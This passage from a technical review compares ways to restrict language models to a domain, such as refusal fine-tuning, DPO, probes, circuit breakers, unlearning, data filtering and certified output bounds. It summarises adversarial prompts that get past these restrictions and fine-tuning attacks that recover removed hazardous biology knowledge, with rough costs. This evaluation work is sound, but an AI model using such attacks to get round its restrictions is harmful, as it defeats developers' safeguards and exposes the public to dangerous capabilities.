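*L* = *L*ᵢₙ + λ*L*ₒᵤₜ,

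where each term measures how improbable the model finds the correct replies. Yunis and colleagues set λ to 1, so answering and refusing count equally.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gives the model two replies to each request and trains it to prefer one. For an intended request, the dataset's answer is the preferred reply and the refusal sentence is the other. For an outside request, the order is reversed. If *y*⁺ is the preferred reply, *y*⁻ the other, *p*₀ a probability under the original model and *p* the same probability under the model in training, the loss is

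−log σ(β[log(*p*(*y*⁺) / *p*₀(*y*⁺)) − log(*p*(*y*⁻) / *p*₀(*y*⁻))]).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the original. The loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two replies, so it can fall even while the preferred reply becomes less likely.

The probe leaves the model's weights alone and works as a gate:

1. The model reads the request, and the probe collects the activations at every layer. It ignores the first token, whose activations are abnormally large.
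2. In each layer, it averages the activations over the remaining tokens and scales the result to length 1, so that no layer dominates.
3. It joins these averages into one long list of numbers and feeds them to a small neural network, which decides whether to accept the request.
4. If the network accepts, a language model writes the answer.

Circuit breakers change the model so that outside requests disrupt its own processing. Let *h*₀ be the original model's activations for a request at certain layers (the 10th and 20th in Mistral), and *h* the activations of the model in training. The loss has one term for each kind of request:

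*L*ᵢₙ = ‖*h*₀ − *h*‖²

*L*ₒᵤₜ = max(0, cos(*h*₀, *h*)).

The first term keeps activations for intended requests unchanged. The second uses the cosine of the angle between the old and new activations, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the activations for outside requests until they are at right angles to the originals. The later layers can't process this input properly, which is why these models so often produce gibberish. The total loss is *a*(*t*)*L*ᵢₙ + *b*(*t*)*L*ₒᵤₜ, where the weights *a* and *b* change during training.

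The sixth method fine-tunes the model, then applies circuit breakers. The circuit-breaker stage therefore preserves the fine-tuned model's behavior on intended requests rather than the original model's.

All of the methods that change the model use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them.

### Accepting several tasks

The table shows the results for all six methods in the experiment described earlier. Mistral had to accept six categories and was trained to refuse program execution and school mathematics. Question answering and general instructions did not appear in training.

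| Method | Answer quality | Intended refused | Seen outside refused | Unseen outside refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.25 | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.46 | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| DPO | 0.21 | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | – | 19% | 100% | 91% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.25 | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 0.46 | 7% | 100% | 54% |

The fine-tuned model refused fewer unseen requests than the model given only the system prompt. Learning to refuse requests for programs and mathematics did not carry over to other subjects, and training on thousands of good answers may have made the model more willing to answer anything.

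Results vary widely between categories, which the averages don't show. In the longer version's tables, the fine-tuned model refused 17% of question-answering requests and 40% of general instructions, while the probe refused 82% and 100%. But the probe also wrongly refused 53% of text-completion requests, 31% of dialogue requests and 24% of sentiment requests, compared with less than 4% in each of the other three intended categories. It would work very well for a service that writes stories, but not for one that completes text.

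Suppose a bot receives 10,000 messages, of which 95% are legitimate and the rest are outside requests of unseen kinds. At the rates in the table, the fine-tuned model would wrongly refuse about 95 legitimate messages and answer 360 outside requests. The probe would wrongly refuse about 1,805 and answer 45. The probe is the better choice only if answering an outside request does more than five times as much harm as refusing a legitimate message. A different threshold on the probe would change these figures, but Yunis and colleagues report only one setting.

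They also ran roughly the reverse experiment. The model had to accept program execution and school mathematics tasks, and it was trained to refuse sentiment analysis, toxic language detection, summarization and text completion. The out-of-domain categories it did not see in training were story composition, dialogue, question answering and general instructions.

| Method | Answer quality | Intended refused | Seen outside refused | Unseen outside refused |
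|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.15 | 16% | 33% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.26 | 0% | 99% | 52% |
| DPO | 0.23 | 1% | 100% | 78% |
| Probe | – | 4% | 100% | 93% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.14 | 16% | 100% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 0.27 | 26% | 100% | 64% |

Fine-tuning's higher generalization score here, 52% instead of 28%, comes mostly from the two added categories, stories and dialogue. In the categories that both experiments tested, its refusal rate rose from 17% to 18% on question answering and from 40% to 50% on general instructions.

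In both experiments, circuit breakers wrongly refused just as many intended requests as the system prompt did, because their first loss term preserves the original model's behavior on intended requests, including its mistakes.

The combined method's 26% refusal rate on intended requests is probably an overestimate. If the model had refused that many, its answer quality should have fallen below that of fine-tuning alone, but it was slightly higher. In the first experiment, the combined method was recorded as refusing 27% of text-completion requests that the fine-tuned model accepted, yet both had the same quality score. The high refusal rates more likely come from a rule that counts repeated patterns as refusals, which Yunis and colleagues applied only to circuit-breaker models, because some correct answers may contain repetition.

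The quality scores are also rough, so small differences between methods mean little. Sentiment analysis and toxic language detection use accuracy, while the other categories use Rouge-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the reply and the reference answer. If that series has *k* words, and the two texts have *m* and *n* words, the score is 2*k* / (*m* + *n*). If the reference is "The mayor resigned on Monday" and the model writes "On Monday the mayor stepped down", the longest shared series has two words, so this correct reply scores 4/11, or 0.36. Yunis and colleagues say they needed only a rough measure because their main interest was refusal.

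### More varied refusals

Yunis and colleagues also tested how many kinds of refusal example a method needs. They restricted Mistral to sentiment analysis and varied the number of outside categories in the training data from one to six, keeping the total number of examples the same. The table shows the average refusal rate on school mathematics, question answering and general instructions, which were all left out of the training data for this experiment. With only a system prompt, the model refused 52% of these requests.

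| Method | 1 category | 2 categories | 5 categories | 6 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 39% | 43% | 68% | 68% |
| DPO | 82% | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| Probe | 28% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Circuit breakers | 74% | 96% | 99% | 66% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 94% | 95% | 84% | 99% |

Adding a second outside category made the biggest difference to the probe. It refused 2% of general instructions when summarization was the only outside category, and all of them once text completion was added. The second category may have kept the probe from learning only to recognize summarization.

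With six categories, DPO refused far more requests than fine-tuning did, but it judged sentiment correctly only 61% of the time, compared with 90% for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning followed by circuit breakers had the best overall result, with 91% accuracy, no wrongful refusals and 99% refusal of unseen requests. The probe wrongly refused 21% of intended requests.

Unstable training seems to explain why circuit breakers fell to 66%. Yunis and colleagues suggest instead that more varied outside requests make it harder to turn all their activations away from the originals. But in the failed run, the model refused only 0.4% of summarization requests, which it had trained on. That is the same rate as the system prompt's, so training had barely changed the model's behavior there. In a separate experiment, they kept the six categories and varied the number of examples. Circuit breakers refused more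 than 99% of unseen requests with 128, 256 or 1,024 examples, but only 52% with 512 and 66% with 2,048. Variety was the same in all five runs, so it can't explain why some failed.

Circuit breakers also needed different settings for different models, and small changes in the number of training steps could change the results a lot. Yunis and colleagues chose each method's default learning rate and number of steps using one combination of tasks, then kept those settings for the rest. Some of the poor results may therefore be due more to bad settings than to the method itself. Training each model several times from different random starting points would show how often a method fails.

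### Narrower domains and smaller models

Yunis and colleagues also ran a sentiment analysis version of the test described above, which used a single kind of summarization. The table shows how often each trained method refused the other tasks in that category, without and with those tasks among the training refusals.

| Method | Other sentiment tasks, left out | Other sentiment tasks, included | Other summarization tasks, left out | Other summarization tasks, included |
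|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 7% | 100% | 18% | 85% |
| DPO | 78% | 100% | 21% | 100% |
| Probe | 91% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Circuit breakers | 95% | 89% | 54% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 99% | 100% | 59% | 99% |

A developer who wants a narrow domain should include requests from the most closely related domains among those the model is trained to refuse. On sentiment, DPO refused none of the intended requests but answered only 0.4% of them correctly. Its loss rewards a wider gap in likelihood between two replies, so training may have made the refusal sentence very unlikely without keeping the right answer likely. An evaluation that measured only acceptance and refusal would have given this model a perfect score on these two sets of requests.

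Larger models generally gave better results in a test of Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The probe did especially badly on the small models. Yunis and colleagues suggest that small models pack information into fewer dimensions, which makes that information harder for a small probe to separate.

### Adversarial prompts

The adversarial tests assumed that users can edit only their own message. The attacks included adding false instructions, showing the model an out-of-domain request it had supposedly answered, starting with an ordinary in-domain exchange, and encoding the request. No method stopped every attack. Yunis and colleagues conclude that circuit breakers hold up better than fine-tuning or DPO. They suggest this is because fine-tuning and DPO mainly change activations near the end of the input, while circuit breakers change them throughout.

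The probe had a weakness that ordinary customers could trigger unintentionally. When Mistral's intended task was summarization, the probe refused every general instruction sent alone, but none that followed a single summarization exchange. It averages activations over the whole conversation, so the earlier exchange probably outweighed the new request. A customer who orders a burrito and then asks for Python code would produce the same pattern.

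The advantage of circuit breakers over fine-tuning also depended on the model. With summarization as the intended task and false instructions in the user's message, the average refusal rates on mathematics, question answering and general instructions were:

| Method | Mistral | Granite |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 99% |
| Circuit breakers | 100% | 41% |

The attack may not have caused fine-tuned Mistral's result in the adversarial test. Yunis and colleagues report two fine-tuning results for Mistral with the same intended task, the same six outside categories and 2,048 examples. On ordinary requests in the three test categories, one model refused 89% and the other almost none. The model in the adversarial test resembles the second, with a similar quality score and almost no refusals. It may have come from a failed training run, in which case it would have answered these requests without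 any attack.

Yunis and colleagues say the probe was best at resisting the rewriting attack when the intended task was sentiment analysis. But in all three of their Mistral tables, the probe's figures for this attack are identical to its figures for the false instructions. They also include values such as 97.3%, which are impossible with the 10 prompts per category used for the rewriting attack. The figures therefore provide no evidence about how the probe handles that attack.

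### How far the ranking carries over

The ranking is based on models with at most 8 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024, and may not hold for current ones. System prompts did badly in these tests, but a stronger model may follow them much better. In Lei and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.1 with only a system prompt refused 95% of questions outside its intended domain and accepted almost every question within it. An operator using a strong model should test a system prompt first, because doing so takes very little effort and the prompt may be enough for an operator such as a shop.

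The methods also have different drawbacks. The probe needs access to activations, and if the answers come from a separate fine-tuned model, two models have to process each accepted request. Fine-tuning followed by circuit breakers needs only one model, but a failure in either stage can spoil the result.

### A smaller test on exam questions

Delcourt and colleagues tested some of the same ideas on Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They treated science and technology questions from MMLU as the intended domain and the exam's other subjects as outside it. They measured accuracy and counted any question a gate blocked as wrong, so a perfect gate would score 0% outside the domain rather than the 25% expected from guessing.

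| Method | Science, 3B | Humanities, 3B | Social sciences, 3B | Science, 1B | Humanities, 1B | Social sciences, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51% | 67% | 59% | 38% | 51% | 44% |
| Refusal prompt | 48% | 52% | 59% | 40% | 45% | 51% |
| Fine-tuning | 50% | 66% | 57% | 37% | 45% | 39% |
| Model as its own gate | 49% | 55% | 65% | 27% | 36% | 38% |
| Probe | 44% | 1% | 1% | 20% | 1% | 1% |

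The results match Yunis and colleagues' findings that prompts restrict small models poorly, that probes block out-of-domain requests well but also block some intended ones, and that probes work better on larger models. The probe preserved about 86% of the 3-billion-parameter model's science score, but only 53% of the smaller model's.

Fine-tuning hardly changed the larger model's accuracy in any subject. Yunis and colleagues measured refusal rate instead, so the two studies' fine-tuning results are not directly comparable. Delcourt and colleagues did not replicate the tests of DPO or circuit breakers.

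Some differences in the table are probably noise. A gate can only block answers, so it shouldn't raise a model's score, yet the larger model scored 6 points higher on social sciences when it acted as its own gate. The article also reports the original models' science scores inconsistently, as 33% and 48% in its text (the figures given earlier) and 38% and 51% in its tables. A gap of a few points is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another, but the probe's effect on subjects outside the intended domain is far too large to be noise.

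### Comparisons from 2026

*Steering to Say No* tested models that take images as well as text. Shifting the models' activations produced higher refusal rates on outside subjects than fine-tuning did in 41 of 48 settings, while instructing the model to adopt a restricted role produced almost no refusals in some settings. The researchers think fine-tuning was unreliable because it used only 200 examples. Its refusal rate ranged from 7.5% to 98% across the eight physics settings. Like the contrast between Mistral and Granite, this range suggests that fine-tuning results in one setting are a poor guide to results in another.

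*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares only gates, using Llama 2 7B with its weights unchanged. Its own gate, which is simpler than Yunis and colleagues' probe, calculates a score, σ(*w* · *z* + *b*), from the last token's activations *z* at one layer, with *w* and *b* learned from examples of intended and outside requests. Li, Wang and colleagues try every layer and keep the one that best separates the two kinds of request on validation examples.

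This probe was compared with four standard detectors, which use the model's output probabilities or the distance between a request's activations and those of intended requests. In four of the five settings, the probe caught 95% of outside requests without blocking any intended ones. The fifth setting was harder because the intended and outside requests were both about banking. In that setting, the probe blocked 18% of intended requests, while each standard detector blocked more than 80%.

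The comparison favors the probe, since the standard detectors don't learn from outside examples. In the banking test, the outside requests used for training also seem to come from the same intents as those used for testing, so the 18% probably applies to outside categories the probe had seen in training. But the outside examples don't explain all of the probe's advantage, because a simpler gate that also learned from outside examples, using only one direction in the activations, blocked 81% of intended requests.

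Li and colleagues also show how to set a gate's threshold so that it wrongly refuses only a chosen share of intended requests. They score *M* intended requests that played no part in training and place the threshold so that only a share ε of them score above it. If future intended requests come from the same distribution, the probability of wrongly refusing one is at most

ε + 1/(*M* + 1).

Yunis and colleagues' probe refused 19% of intended requests in one experiment and 4% in another, which makes it hard to compare with methods that refused 1%. Setting the threshold to limit refusals of intended requests would let evaluators compare gates at similar acceptance rates. With 199 requests and ε = 5%, the limit is 5.5%. Evaluators would still have to choose the requests outside the intended domain, because the limit doesn't cover them.

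## Does lost ability come back after further training?

Suppose a restriction lowers a model's chemistry score from 65% to 25%, and an hour of training on chemistry texts brings it back to 60%. An hour is far too short to teach chemistry to a model that never learned it, so the restriction probably only blocked access to the knowledge and left most of it in the weights. A relearning test is used to detect this fast recovery, and it matters most for models with public weights because anyone can train them further.

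Retraining a model on chemistry texts to see whether its lost knowledge returns can also teach it chemistry. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that relearning time has no reliable baseline. If a model recovers after 200 training steps, that doesn't show whether the facts were hidden or the model learned them again. An evaluator can give the same training to a model that never learned the subject and compare the two, or train on some of the removed facts and test on others unrelated to them.

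### Comparison with a model that never learned the subject

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, the outside domain, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities in both languages until the two nearly matched, so a test of their outputs would have found about equally little ability in Korean. But when both models were trained on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual one learned it much faster. The same happened with arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the outside domain.

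A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same English-only outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. All three models behaved alike before the relearning test, so the difference in speed must have come from what the bilingual model's weights still contained.

With such a control, an evaluator can separate recovery from new learning. Let *R* be the restricted model's score after the extra training, *O* the original model's score after the same training, and *C* the score of the model that never learned the subject, again after the same training. Then

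recovered share = (*R* − *C*) / (*O* − *C*).

If *R* is 60%, *O* is 70% and *C* is 40%, the recovered share is 20/30, or two-thirds. Subtracting the 25% chance level instead of *C* would give 35/45, or 78%, because it would count what the model newly learned in training as recovered knowledge.

The control is expensive, and few developers will train a second large model just to leave out chemistry. For hazardous biology, researchers can test unlearning methods using matched 6.9-billion-parameter models that EleutherAI has released, trained with and without text on that subject.

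### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger's design uses only one model. After the developer has made the model forget a set of facts, the evaluator splits them at random into two groups, *T* and *V*, trains the model on *T* and tests it on *V*. The facts have to be independent, like the years of an earthquake and an unrelated treaty, so that knowing those in *T* doesn't help anyone guess those in *V*. If the score on *V* rises anyway, the training must have recovered hidden knowledge, since it couldn't have taught those facts.

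They also give a precise meaning to removal. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the model's weights after its original training, and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the fact if

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different. Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so the score on *V* stands in for it.

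In 2024, Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B. They used the years of twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects, hazardous-knowledge questions with overlaps removed, and random birth years for invented people, which they first taught the model. In each run, they trained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157. The unlearning methods were Gradient Difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, with settings that reduced the model's accuracy by at most 5% on material it was meant to keep.

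They measured recovery by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy on *V* after training by the original model's accuracy after the same training. For the three sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining, this ratio was at least 88% with every unlearning method. In one test, even when they applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the material to keep fell to 25%, training on some of the years still brought back high accuracy on the others.

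The ratio does not correct for guessing. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a model that guessed every answer would score about 25%, giving a ratio of 42%. A ratio of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, which is 79% of the original's margin above chance, so most of the knowledge survived even after correcting for guessing.

With the invented birth years, by contrast, the ratio was below 35% for Gradient Difference and training on wrong answers. Complete removal would look similar, since a Llama model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2% after the same training. Deeb and Roger suspect that models learn facts more shallowly in fine-tuning and that this learning is easier to reverse. A developer who tests a method by teaching a model invented facts and then removing them may therefore overestimate how well it would work on real chemistry.

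To check that their test could find hidden facts, they built a model that certainly had some. They taught it the birth years while holding the second half of its layers fixed, then held the first half fixed during unlearning so that the facts stayed there. The model also had to keep other people's birth years, so it couldn't hide all of them. After unlearning, its accuracy on the hidden birth years was 35%, and training on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

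The test could still miss hidden facts if each one were stored in a different part of the network. It is also hard to apply to skills. Deeb and Roger give the example of programming, which is hard to split into two halves so that learning one doesn't help with the other. This is a serious gap for allowlists, because they exclude many skills as well as facts.

### How to report recovery

The number of training steps is a poor measure of how hard recovery is. Plotting score against the number of outside examples shows how much data an attacker would have to find, and plotting it against computing time shows how much computing the training would take. The original model and the never-trained control belong on the same graphs.

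A poorly chosen learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights, can make a weak restriction look strong, because the model hardly changes if the rate is too low and training damages it if the rate is too high. Lee and colleagues therefore train at several rates and report the highest score outside the intended domain at each point in training. Deeb and Roger did an especially wide search on a model whose designers had added noise to its internal representations to resist fine-tuning. They recovered about as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

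The control model has to go through the same search for the best result as the model being tested. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, measured accuracy after each of six passes through the data, and kept the highest score. With only 157 test questions, picking the best of so many results could lift a guessing model's score several points above 25%. That may largely explain why the model that had never seen the birth years scored 31.2%.

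### Bringing out an ability takes less training than teaching it

Another way to tell recovery from new learning is to limit how much the training can add. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) did this by training only a few of a model's parameters, chosen at random. Training 10 to 100 of them closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of text. That is too little to hold a new subject, so the training must mostly change how the model uses what it already has. An evaluator could run the same test on a restricted model. If training 100 parameters restored much of its ability in chemistry, the model had kept that knowledge despite the restriction.

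Researchers have also tried to directly measure excess description length, the number of bits of generalizable information that a model takes in from its training data. *Bits That Count* (2026) finds that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude fewer bits than teaching a new one to a similar level, and sometimes takes only a single example.

The shape of the learning curve may also help show whether an ability is hidden or absent. According to *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), a model that already has the ability learns less and less from each further example. When the ability is absent, the amount learned per example may rise for a while as the model builds something new. Pretraining a model on related tasks can turn the second pattern into the first, which is good evidence that the pattern depends on what the model knew beforehand.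 Evaluators might therefore not need a control model, but a restriction designed to interfere with fine-tuning could make a hidden ability look absent.

### Models trained to resist fine-tuning

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, designed a restriction of this kind for models that classify or generate images. Its training repeats these steps:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on outside images for 50 steps, as an attacker might, with a randomly chosen learning rate and batch size.
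2. After each step, measure the copy's error on other outside images.
3. Change the original model's weights in the direction that would make those errors larger.
4. Train the original on intended images, so that it stays good at its own task.

If *f* is the model, φ(*f*) the model after an attacker's fine-tuning, and *L* the error, the aim is to minimize

−E[*L*(φ(*f*))] on outside images + μ E[*L*(*f*)] on intended images,

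where μ sets how much the intended task counts. The non-transferable learning of 2021 also pushed up the error on outside images, but only for the model as released. SOPHON pushes up the error that remains after the attack.

In the main test, a classifier had to stay accurate on ten simple classes of photograph and resist fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes. After 5,000 steps of fine-tuning all weights, the unprotected model reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a model restricted with the 2021 method reached 84–87%. A network trained from random weights reached 62.7%. The SOPHON model reached at most 15.2%, where guessing would give 10%. SOPHON lowered accuracy on the intended images from 99.6% to 96.2%.

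Lack of knowledge can't explain this result, since the network with random weights had no knowledge of the outside images and still learned far more. The training had made SOPHON's weights a bad starting point. So slow relearning doesn't prove that knowledge is absent, even when the model learns more slowly than the control. The extra resistance also has little practical value, because an attacker can discard the weights and train a new network.

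A later benchmark found SOPHON much weaker. Hong and colleagues tested it and four other methods on two photograph collections, CIFAR and STL, using a different kind of network. Their 15 attacks fine-tuned the models on intended images, fine-tuned them on labeled outside images, or adapted them to unlabeled outside images. Each attack used a tenth as many images as the original training set. The table shows the highest accuracy on outside images that each kind of attack reached. An ordinary classifier scored 65.7% on outside images without fine-tuning.

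| Method | Before attack | Intended images | Labeled outside images | Unlabeled outside images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL (the 2021 method) | 9.9% | 44.3% | 37.8% | 52.8% |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7% | 61.0% | 15.9% | 63.8% |
| H-NTL | 9.9% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 42.1% |
| SOPHON | 24.8% | 60.1% | 72.9% | 56.7% |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3% | 60.6% | 58.4% | 43.6% |

Every method failed badly against at least one kind of attack. SOPHON, the only one of the five designed to resist fine-tuning on outside images, did worst against that attack. Even before the attack, its accuracy on intended images was 69.5%, compared with 88.2% for the ordinary classifier. Hong and colleagues warn that SOPHON may not resist kinds of fine-tuning that weren't included in its training. But their results don't include a network trained from scratch on the same few images, so it is unclear how much of the 72.9% was new learning.

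CUTI-domain's accuracy reached only 15.9% in the attacks that used labels, but 63.8% in the attacks that didn't. Labels can't make an attacker's job harder, because the attacker can ignore them, so the gap shows why the attack needs tuning. Someone who ran only the labeled attacks would have concluded that the method was robust. In one of those attacks, accuracy fell to about 10% on both intended and outside images, so the fine-tuning had probably broken the model.

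### Moving the wanted abilities to a new network

The experiment in which a model with random initial weights learned to copy English-only outputs suggests a way to make unlearning last. Lee and colleagues first applied an ordinary unlearning method, then trained a fresh network to copy the unlearned model's outputs. The new network learns only from those outputs, which show little of the outside ability, so it mostly doesn't acquire whatever remains hidden in the old weights. These copies relearned Korean or multiplication much more slowly than the unlearned models they came from, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data.

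The copy's quality is limited by its teacher's. In arithmetic, the teacher unlearned with RMU scored 62% on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division. A teacher trained instead to spread its predictions evenly on problems outside the intended domain scored 80% and 1.3%. The copy of the RMU model was clearly less resistant to relearning than the copy of the other model.

Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. If θ is the unlearned model's weights and *N* is random noise, the damaged weights are

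θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβ*N*.

The parameter α sets how much of the unlearned model's weights is replaced by noise, from none at α = 0 to all at α = 1, and β sets the scale of the noise. The damaged model is then trained to copy the unlearned one. A higher α slows relearning but makes this repair take longer. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. The method used 60–80% of the computation needed for that retraining and required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

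The results were less impressive on a realistic model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The method slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88% on average. Other methods reached a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

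### Keeping the knowledge in one place

*Beyond Data Filtering* describes a method that gathers biology knowledge in a small reserved set of weights by letting text labeled as biology change only those weights during pretraining. To test how well the removal of this knowledge lasts, the researchers trained several restricted models on an even mix of biology and other text until the models predicted biology text as well as a model trained on everything.

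| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after ordinary training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter (biology removed) | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter (neighboring subjects removed too) | 350 | 92 million |
| Biology gathered in reserved weights, then deleted | 350 | 92 million |

The full training collection held about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion). To regain the lost ability, the two filtered models and the one with deleted weights needed roughly two-thirds of that amount, which is close to learning the subject from scratch, while the RMU model needed less than a tenth.

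Reserved weights did no better than strict filtering on this test, but they handle text that the labeling missed better. In an experiment with children's stories in English and Spanish, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. A filter that missed the same stories would have let the model learn from all 144 million tokens, but the model with reserved weights predicted Spanish only about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. This leakage was smaller in larger models, although the largest in that comparison had only 64 million parameters, while the biology model had 254 million.

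### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* tested filtering on a larger scale. The stricter of its two filters removed every document with at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The other used a classifier in the last phase of training to restore harmless documents. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on common sense, reading comprehension and the parts of MMLU outside biology.

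Other researchers usually undid existing defenses within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. EleutherAI trained its filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats, and they still showed substantial resistance to this training. Circuit breakers failed even after training on general Wikipedia articles, while the same training left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The Wikipedia text could hardly have taught the models about biological threats, so the models with circuit breakers must already have had that knowledge.

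The 10,000-step figure calls for some caution. EleutherAI used a single learning rate and reported the average of four runs, while an attacker would search for the best rate and keep the best run. The unfiltered model scored only about 50% on WMDP-Bio, so there wasn't much knowledge to recover. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at $3 per chip-hour, although an attacker would also need the text to train on.

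EleutherAI also added false documents about biological threats to the training data, hoping this would make the correct information harder to learn later. The false documents gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. EleutherAI tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model largely stopped it from using the abstracts, but no combination of defenses stopped an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. Testing these attacks only separately would not have revealed this weakness.

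### What counts as a fair test

Feng, Xu and colleagues argue that existing evaluations of unlearning are inconclusive. One of their objections is that some relearning tests give a model so much new information that it learns the subject again, which makes successful unlearning look like failure. This is a strong objection to a test that trains a model on hazardous biology and reports only its final score. It applies much less to Deeb and Roger's results, because they tested the model on facts that were not in the training set and didn't follow from the facts in it.

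A model's failure to recover an ability is harder to interpret than recovery. The evaluator may have chosen a bad learning rate, as seems to have happened with CUTI-domain, or the designer may have made the weights hard to train, as with SOPHON. Relearning tests are therefore much better at showing that knowledge survived than that it is gone.

Researchers also disagree about whether removal is the right standard. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that making information hard enough to reach could be sufficient for safety, but they still prefer removal as the goal because developers have often overestimated how hard their models are to break. However, if recovering the knowledge takes millions of dollars' worth of data, many attackers will give up even if traces of it remain in the weights.

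How much protection the need for retraining provides depends on the attacker's alternatives. If an equally capable model that already knows the subject is free to download, the restriction protects no one, however much training recovery takes. If there is no such model, a restriction can at most make recovery take as much training as teaching the subject to a model that never learned it. RMU fell far short of that in the biology test. The RMU model needed 13 million tokens of training, compared with 92 million for the strictly filtered model.

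## Can behaviour outside the domain be bounded mathematically?

A test shows only how a system responded to the inputs that the evaluator tried, so an untried prompt could still get past the restriction. A certificate, by contrast, is a proved upper limit on the probability that a system gives certain outputs. It holds for every input, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Running the system more often can't produce such a limit. Even a single prompt has too many possible replies to list, and plain sampling rarely finds the unlikely ones. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to steer a model toward harmful replies, which gives a better lower limit on the chance of harm. This can expose an unsafe system, but certifying a restriction requires an upper limit that holds for every prompt. Emde and colleagues get one by checking each reply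 with a second model that never sees the prompt.

### Certificates for one text and for many

Let *M*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the system replies to prompt *x* with exactly the text *y*. The system has an *atomic certificate* of ε(*y*) for that text if

*M*(*y* | *x*) ≤ ε(*y*) for every prompt *x*.

It has a *domain certificate* of ε for a forbidden set *F* if

*M*(*y* | *x*) ≤ ε for every prompt *x* and every text *y* in *F*.

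The domain certificate limits the probability of each forbidden text separately, but not the total probability that the model produces a forbidden text. Limiting the total would require adding up the limits for every text in *F*, and nobody can list them all.

Emde and colleagues imagine an operator who handles 10 requests per second and can tolerate one out-of-domain reply per year, and they recommend an ε of about 10⁻⁹. Ten requests per second is about 315 million per year, so this ε meets the target if *F* contains one text. If *F* contains 1,000 texts, the same certificate allows up to 315 forbidden replies per year.

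### How VALID works

The method, VALID (Verified Adversarial LLM Output via Iterative Dismissal), uses a capable main model and a small guide model trained from scratch only on text from the intended domain.

1. The main model reads the prompt *x* and proposes a reply *y*. Let *L*(*y* | *x*) be the probability it gave that reply.
2. The guide calculates its own probability for the reply, *G*(*y*), without seeing the prompt.
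3. The system returns the reply if log₂(*L*(*y* | *x*) / *G*(*y*)) ≤ *kN*, where *N* is the reply's length in tokens and *k* sets how strict the check is.
4. Otherwise the main model tries again. After *T* rejected replies, the system abstains.

The bound follows from the third step. If the check rejects *y* for a given prompt, the system never returns it, so its probability is zero. If the check accepts *y*, then *L*(*y* | *x*) is at most 2^(*kN*) · *G*(*y*). The chance of returning *y* on any one try is no greater than the chance that the main model proposes it, and there are at most *T* tries. Therefore

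*M*(*y* | *x*) ≤ *T* · 2^(*kN*) · *G*(*y*).

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so no prompt can raise the limit.

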